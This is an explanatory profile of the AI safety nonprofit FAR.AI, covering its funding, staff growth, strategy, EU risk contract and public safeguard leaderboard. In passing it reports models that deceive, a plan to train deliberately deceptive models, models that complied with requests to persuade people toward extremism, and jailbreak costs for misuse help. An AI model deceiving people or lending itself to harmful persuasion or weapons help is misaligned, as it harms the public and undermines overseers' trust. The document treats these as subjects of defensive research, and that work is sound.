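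Of the four kinds of support, this one has the clearest result, because a project that had needed a host became an independent organisation in about two years. FAR.AI deserves some of the credit for that, but much less for anything the dialogues achieve, since the Forum organised them and the scientists wrote the statements. The cost of the help is also hard to know, because the announcement gives neither the Forum's budget nor its funders.

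FAR.AI also received two Open Philanthropy grants in 2024 for the independent researchers whom Ethan Perez mentored. The first, in January, was for $645,750. Open Philanthropy originally listed the second at $2.4 million. *FAR.AI — AI Alignment Research Projects (July 2024)*, on Longterm Wiki, a site that compiles data on AI safety funding, lists what is almost certainly the same grant at $680,000, with a note that the amount was updated in September 2025. If the lower figure is correct, the two grants total about $1.3 million instead of just over $3 million. The note gives no reason for the reduction.

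### Grants

FAR.AI also runs a grant programme with $12 million from Open Philanthropy, according to *Programs* and FAR.AI's *Grantmaking*. Neither gives a starting date, but Longterm Wiki's *FAR AI — AI Safety Regranting* dates the money to June 2024, so the programme probably began around then or soon after. The programme is a form of regranting, in which a large funder gives money to an organisation closer to the field and lets it choose the recipients.

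Researchers can't apply to FAR.AI for grants and must be nominated by experts with a strong track record, because FAR.AI has limited capacity to evaluate proposals. It has promised public calls "soon" for at least a year. The promise appears in *Grantmaking*, which still uses the name Open Philanthropy, and in *Programs*, which FAR.AI updated after Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in 2025.

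FAR.AI lists four grants:

- Nicholas Tomlin at UC Berkeley is trying to explain the decisions of AI systems that outperform people, starting with games such as chess and Go.
- Wenbo Guo at UC Santa Barbara is building automated tests that attack language models, both during training and in use.
- Ashwinee Panda at the University of Maryland is looking for ways to make a model's safety training harder to undo, for example by further training or by writing the beginning of its answer for it.
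- Florian Tramèr at ETH Zurich is studying several weaknesses, including poisoned training data and instructions hidden in the material a model reads.

Three of these are about attacks and defences, FAR.AI's speciality, and the fourth involves Go, the subject of its best-known paper. They fit FAR.AI's stated plan of building a field around its initial ideas much better than the workshop programmes do. Choosing projects this way may also be sensible, since FAR.AI can judge proposals in this area better than in most others.

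FAR.AI doesn't give amounts for the four grants. It has probably made other grants that it doesn't list, or has yet to spend much of the $12 million. Otherwise, the four grants would average $3 million each, a very large sum for a university research project.

Nomination is quick and uses experts' judgement, but it favours researchers those experts already know. FAR.AI says the programme is for academics and independent researchers, but all four listed recipients work at universities. Gleave started the Fund partly for researchers without an institution, who are probably also the least likely to know a prominent expert willing to nominate them.

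## Funding, growth and the turn to adoption

The $12 million for grants makes FAR.AI look richer than it is, because the money appears in its accounts but has to go to other researchers. The best-known figures for its finances also measure different things:

| Date | Amount | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | $625,000 | One general support grant from Open Philanthropy |
| 2023 | $8.1 million | Revenue (FAR.AI spent $2.8 million) |
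| 2024 | $24.3 million | Revenue (FAR.AI spent $8.6 million) |
| 2025 | Over $30 million | Commitments from several funders |

The 2023 figures come from Kindora, a website that republishes data from tax filings. The 2024 figures come from a ProPublica page that Longterm Wiki summarises. FAR.AI posts the filings themselves on its disclosures page.

Over three years, FAR.AI's funding grew much less than the almost fiftyfold increase these amounts suggest, because the $625,000 was only part of its income in 2022. Grantable, a database of grants compiled from tax filings, lists $1.4 million for that year, including $524,000 from Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving.

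A year's revenue can include money for later years, because charities usually record a firm multi-year pledge in full when the donor makes it. Good Ventures' *FAR.AI — General Support (2024)* lists $2.16 million over three years, or $720,000 a year. Revenue can also include money for other people's work. The other grants that Grantable dates to 2024 total about $8 million, so FAR.AI's revenue of $24.3 million that year is hard to explain unless it includes the $12 million for regranting. If it does, about half of the revenue was for research elsewhere.

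These totals also include some of the money for Ethan Perez's projects. In 2023 Manifold for Charity gave $400,100 for his computing and other research expenses. Good Ventures' payment of $676,180 in 2025 also supports the lower figure for the second 2024 grant for researchers he mentored.

Commitments are even harder to compare with revenue because they may be paid over several years or depend on conditions. FAR.AI's announcement, *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, does not include a payment schedule or a breakdown by funder.

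Spending, which tripled between 2023 and 2024, is a better guide to the organisation's size, although it includes any grants FAR.AI made. If FAR.AI doubled its 2024 spending to about $17 million a year, $30 million would last less than two years. That would be comfortable for a nonprofit with savings, but far short of fiftyfold growth.

### From 15 researchers to 30

FAR.AI planned to spend much of the new money on staff. In January 2026 it announced that it would grow from 15 to more than 30 researchers over the next year. In July its team page, *Meet the people behind FAR.AI*, listed 20 technical staff, including a head of engineering, a research project manager and a technical policy researcher. FAR.AI had therefore added between two and five researchers in half a year, depending on how many of those three count as researchers. At a steady pace toward 30, it would have added seven or eight.

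Some of its hiring probably replaced people who had left. Stefan Heimersheim, who joined the technical staff in the second half of 2025, was no longer on the page. Vits Voronkov became chief operating officer around the start of 2026, but by July Boston Nyer held the job.

Even so, FAR.AI had grown much larger. The page listed about 43 staff, compared with the equivalent of 11.5 full-time people in December 2023. Slightly under half were technical staff on both dates, so research had grown about as fast as the rest of the organisation, including events, communications and finance.

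Under the January plan, FAR.AI would also start a technical governance division to work with governments and think tanks on ways of checking developers' safety claims, and would train at least 20 fellows a year. *From Discovery to Deployment* describes the fellowship as a paid, full-time job for three to six months on a single research project that could lead to a permanent position. The Fund's 2022 contracts had offered engineers a similar way into the field.

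By 2028 FAR.AI aims to achieve three to five "major technical breakthroughs", influence the safety standards that leading developers adopt, and inform key decision makers. It did not define a breakthrough, but it hoped some of its research could prove as transformative as reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method of training models on people's ratings of their answers. Three to five such results in as many years would be extraordinary for any laboratory. Informing decision makers is much easier, and FAR.AI had arguably done so already with its Washington conferences. The goal of influencing safety standards is the most useful for judging FAR.AI, because outsiders can check whether a developer has changed its standards, even if they can't always tell why.

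### Gleave's argument about the dropped baton

Gleave explained why FAR.AI wanted to do so many things in a September 2025 interview with Nathan Labenz, The Cognitive Revolution's *Full-Stack AI Safety*. He thinks a safety idea has to pass through a long series of steps before it protects anyone:

1. Someone gets a first result. FAR.AI can do this with its own researchers.
2. A research field forms around the idea, because a small team is rarely enough. Events can help. Redwood Research pioneered AI control, for example, and FAR.AI helped it run conferences on the subject.
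3. Someone tests the idea rigorously and on a large scale. Gleave distinguished this "definitive research" from the exploratory kind.
4. AI companies start to use the technique, ideally because it works so well that they have no reason not to.
5. Governments may then recommend or require it. This matters most when a technique would benefit everyone but no single company gains by going first.

Gleave illustrated the later steps with FAR.AI's work on lie detectors. The method seemed to reduce deception in small models, so FAR.AI wanted to try it on models several orders of magnitude larger, and to train deliberately deceptive models to see whether they could beat it. If the method still worked, FAR.AI would release more honest versions of well-known open models, such as DeepSeek R1. It would then encourage developers to adopt the method, and finally tell governments that it had become normal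 practice. Gleave wanted a law requiring developers to use something at least as good as the method, without naming it.

Most AI safety nonprofits choose one of these steps, which keeps them focused. Gleave complained that they finish their part and try to pass the baton, but "there's no one to pick it up". He thought FAR.AI should be willing to do every step itself, just as a startup has to both build its product and find customers.

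The argument is plausible, but Gleave didn't name an idea that had failed this way. Some safety techniques probably go unused because they are expensive or don't work well enough, and another organisation promoting them wouldn't fix that. His third step would at least help tell these cases apart, since a large test can show that an idea doesn't deserve adoption.

In June 2026, according to a summary in *News*, FAR.AI reported that undetected deception fell as models grew, provided that the lie detector's training data covered the kind of material used in the later training. That condition could be hard to meet, because a developer cannot always anticipate every situation in which a model might lie.

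FAR.AI's persuasion tests better show what happens between the fourth and fifth steps. In 2025 it found that many leading models would try to persuade people of harmful things, such as joining extremist groups, when simply asked to, and it told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025), its newsletter from that autumn, reports that newer versions of these companies' models tried far less often, with the rate falling by more than 50 percentage points in some cases. FAR.AI said its disclosure prompted fixes at OpenAI and Google, although the companies may have been working on the problem anyway.

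The improvement at Google didn't last. When FAR.AI repeated the test in February 2026, the GPT and Claude models refused almost all requests on extreme topics, but Google's new Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request. A company that fixes a problem voluntarily can bring it back in its next model, which is a good reason for Gleave to want governments involved. It also means FAR.AI has to keep checking new models after a company adopts one of its ideas.

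### From three pillars to a pipeline

In late 2023 FAR.AI had described its work as three pillars: research, field-building events and the FAR.Labs office. Each could be useful on its own. For example, the office could help its members whether or not FAR.AI's research succeeded.

By November 2026, *FAR.AI is an AI security research and adoption non-profit* set out an operating model in five parts:

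- **Foundational research:** FAR.AI's own staff develop new solutions.
- **Field building:** events and grants draw other researchers to those ideas.
- **Applied research:** FAR.AI builds prototypes of the field's best ideas at close to the scale of the leading models.
- **Adoption:** it tests models before release, advises their developers, trains government staff and brings decision makers together.
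- **Incentives:** it publishes evaluations and rankings of models' safety and advises governments, to encourage companies to invest more.

The first three follow Gleave's steps closely, and the main addition is the public ranking. In the interview, he mostly expected companies to adopt techniques because they were good, and governments to follow. A ranking can also embarrass a company into improving when it has no commercial reason to improve and no law requires it to.

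A ranking therefore suits the kind of research that FAR.AI's December 2023 rule favoured. FAR.Labs fits awkwardly into the new model, whose description doesn't mention coworking.

### A government contract and a public ranking

In February 2026, FAR.AI announced that the European Commission's AI Office had chosen it to lead a group assessing whether AI models could help someone build or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The office helps enforce the EU's AI Act, which requires extra scrutiny of general-purpose models that pose risks across society.

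According to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026), the work will take three years. The group will hold workshops with the AI Office to model how an attack might happen and decide what level of risk should cause concern. It will then develop tests, try to get past models' safeguards, and brief the Commission on new models and incidents. FAR.AI's main partners are SaferAI, which specialises in risk modelling, and SecureBio (2026), which announced the biological part separately. Three subcontractors will provide expertise. FAR.AI is also a subcontractor on a separate project about harmful manipulation.

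The contract gives FAR.AI a more direct route to regulators than a conference does, since the AI Office has asked for the work and needs it to do its job. But FAR.AI will mostly supply measurements, not persuade the Commission to require a technique that FAR.AI invented. The money is probably modest. All six parts of the tender are worth €9 million together, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* (2025). An even split would leave €1.5 million for this part, shared among six organisations over three years.

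In July, FAR.AI launched the AI Security Leaderboard, which ranks leading models by how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. FAR.AI found that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack it tried. It also released a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, consisting of defences that at least some developers already use. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems. This is close to the rule Gleave had described a year earlier, that a company may choose its own technique as long as it is good enough.

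The standard should be easier to defend than one based on new research, because no company can call it impossible when a competitor has already met it. But it will do little to make the best-defended models safer, because those models already meet it.

### What breadth costs

In 2026 FAR.AI's 20 technical staff worked on deception, persuasion, interpretability and ways of tracing a model's behaviour to its training data, as well as the Leaderboard and separate tests of Chinese models. The European contract adds three years of obligations to a government. With so much work spread across so few people, FAR.AI could easily end up with several projects that are each too small to matter.

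Gleave accepted in the interview that a specialised organisation can be much more focused. He sees FAR.AI's breadth as a response to gaps left by other organisations, and said he would love to have more competitors so that FAR.AI wouldn't have to do so many things.

Even now, FAR.AI may not need to do every step itself. Redwood developed AI control, and FAR.AI helped with the conferences. In the European project, FAR.AI leads a group in which SecureBio handles biology and SaferAI handles much of the risk modelling. In both cases, specialists worked together and FAR.AI provided something the others lacked. These examples support Gleave's view that someone has to connect the steps, but they don't show that one organisation has to do them all.

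Doing several kinds of work helps FAR.AI's research on safeguards. People who break into models for the Leaderboard learn which defences fail, and FAR.AI's researchers can work on those next. Staff who have tested GPT-5 are also more useful to the European Commission than people who have only read about it. The case for combining coworking, journalism workshops and research is weaker, because they share little except their subject and a finance team.

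### Working with the companies it ranks

At the end of the interview, Labenz asked whether FAR.AI might become a private regulator if a law created such bodies. Gleave said this wasn't part of the main plan, but FAR.AI would be very interested if nobody else stepped forward. He thought FAR.AI was on good terms with both governments and leading AI companies because it had no "hard power" over them. Overseeing companies, he said, would take away some of its ability to bring people together and make independent recommendations. He thought this might still be worthwhile, and that FAR.AI could avoid the conflict by moving either the regulatory work or the events into a separate organisation.

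FAR.AI has since moved closer to that position. The Leaderboard has no legal force, but a bad result can embarrass a company. Under the European contract, FAR.AI helps assess models for an office with enforcement powers. It also offers consulting to the models' developers and invites their staff to its workshops. A researcher from a low-ranked company might be less willing to discuss a failed safeguard at a FAR.AI event, even off the record.

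In November 2026 FAR.AI's operating model still combined events, consulting and rankings. Splitting off the events, as it did with the Safe AI Forum, would help.

Under the consulting policy in *We are committed to transparency*, FAR.AI's leaders must approve each contract, and the organization must keep the right to publish what it learns, apart from confidential information. FAR.AI reports that it has turned down contracts that restricted this right. It may withhold a finding to prevent harm, for instance until a company has fixed a vulnerability, but not to protect a company from its competitors.

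Confidentiality is the weak point, because FAR.AI signs non-disclosure agreements and often can't talk about models it tested before release. It promises never to accept limits on what it may say about publicly available models, which protects the Leaderboard. But a company could still learn about FAR.AI's methods through private testing and prepare for a later ranking. FAR.AI helped OpenAI and Anthropic find weaknesses in GPT-5 and Opus 4 in 2025, and those two companies' newer models came out best in 2026. This is most likely because they had invested more in safeguards, but FAR.AI's earlier help may have contributed. If it did, that would be good for safety but would make the comparison slightly less fair.

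The policy also caps income from for-profit developers at 10% of annual revenue. Revenue rises sharply in a year with large multi-year grants, and the cap rises with it, so a cap based on spending would be a stronger safeguard. In 2024 the policy would have allowed $2.4 million, more than a quarter of what FAR.AI spent. Actual consulting income was well below that. According to Longterm Wiki's summary, contributions made up 95.7% of revenue, which leaves about $1 million for everything else.

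### Who pays

FAR.AI depends much more on Open Philanthropy than on AI companies, although its tax records make this hard to see. National Philanthropic Trust is the largest donor in Grantable's list, mostly because of a payment of $14,420,253. That is exactly the sum of two Open Philanthropy grants, the $12 million for regranting and the $2,420,253 for communications and outreach that Good Ventures lists, so the Trust was almost certainly passing along Open Philanthropy's money. Silicon Valley Community Foundation appears to have done the same with the $625,000 in 2022.

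Together with Good Ventures' direct payments, these come to $16.4 million of the $31.5 million that Grantable records for 2022 to 2025, or about half. If the rest of the Silicon Valley foundation's payments also came from Open Philanthropy, the share rises to about 85%. Excluding the $12 million for regranting, the share is between roughly a quarter and three-quarters. The higher figures are more likely, since the foundation gave $6 million in 2024, close to the $5.7 million that Open Philanthropy recommended that year for general support, events and the coworking space. Grantable's data doesn't cover governments or individual donors, so the true share of all income is somewhat lower.

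FAR.AI risks having to shrink quickly if Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, changes its priorities. Those priorities already affect FAR.AI's fundraising. In autumn 2025 it was seeking up to $4 million a year for areas its existing donors didn't cover, including CBRN defences, technical governance, persuasion and attempts to break models' safeguards. The donors' preferences haven't prevented this work, which is now some of FAR.AI's most visible, but FAR.AI had to look elsewhere for the money. The European contract helped in one of these areas.

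FAR.AI has been trying to broaden its funding. Besides Coefficient Giving, it named Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and the AI Safety Fund among its main supporters in 2025. The UK's AI Security Institute also funded it. In early 2026 FAR.AI was also looking for donors outside AI safety.

One of these sources, the AI Safety Fund, has direct links to AI companies. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI put money into it alongside several philanthropists, and it is now run by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body the four companies founded. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists FAR.AI among 11 organisations that shared just over $5 million, an average of about $460,000. That is too little to give the companies much influence over FAR.AI. It is also some reassurance that Google's model did badly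 on the Leaderboard even though Google had helped pay for the fund.

Outside judgements of FAR.AI are harder to separate from its funding. Its donation page, *Invest in a future where AI benefits everyone*, cites endorsements from Founders Pledge and Coefficient Giving, both of which have given it money. They may well have looked closely before giving, but funders have some reason to think well of their own choices. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, Labenz, who is not a funder, called the Leaderboard "the first systematic, head-to-head evaluation" of safeguards against misuse. However, he was introducing an interview with Gleave and hadn't tested the results.

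The competitive awards are better evidence. The AI Safety Fund chose its 11 projects from more than 100 proposals, and FAR.AI's group won the European contract through a public tender. In both cases, funders with other options decided that FAR.AI could do the work, but they were judging proposals before seeing any results.
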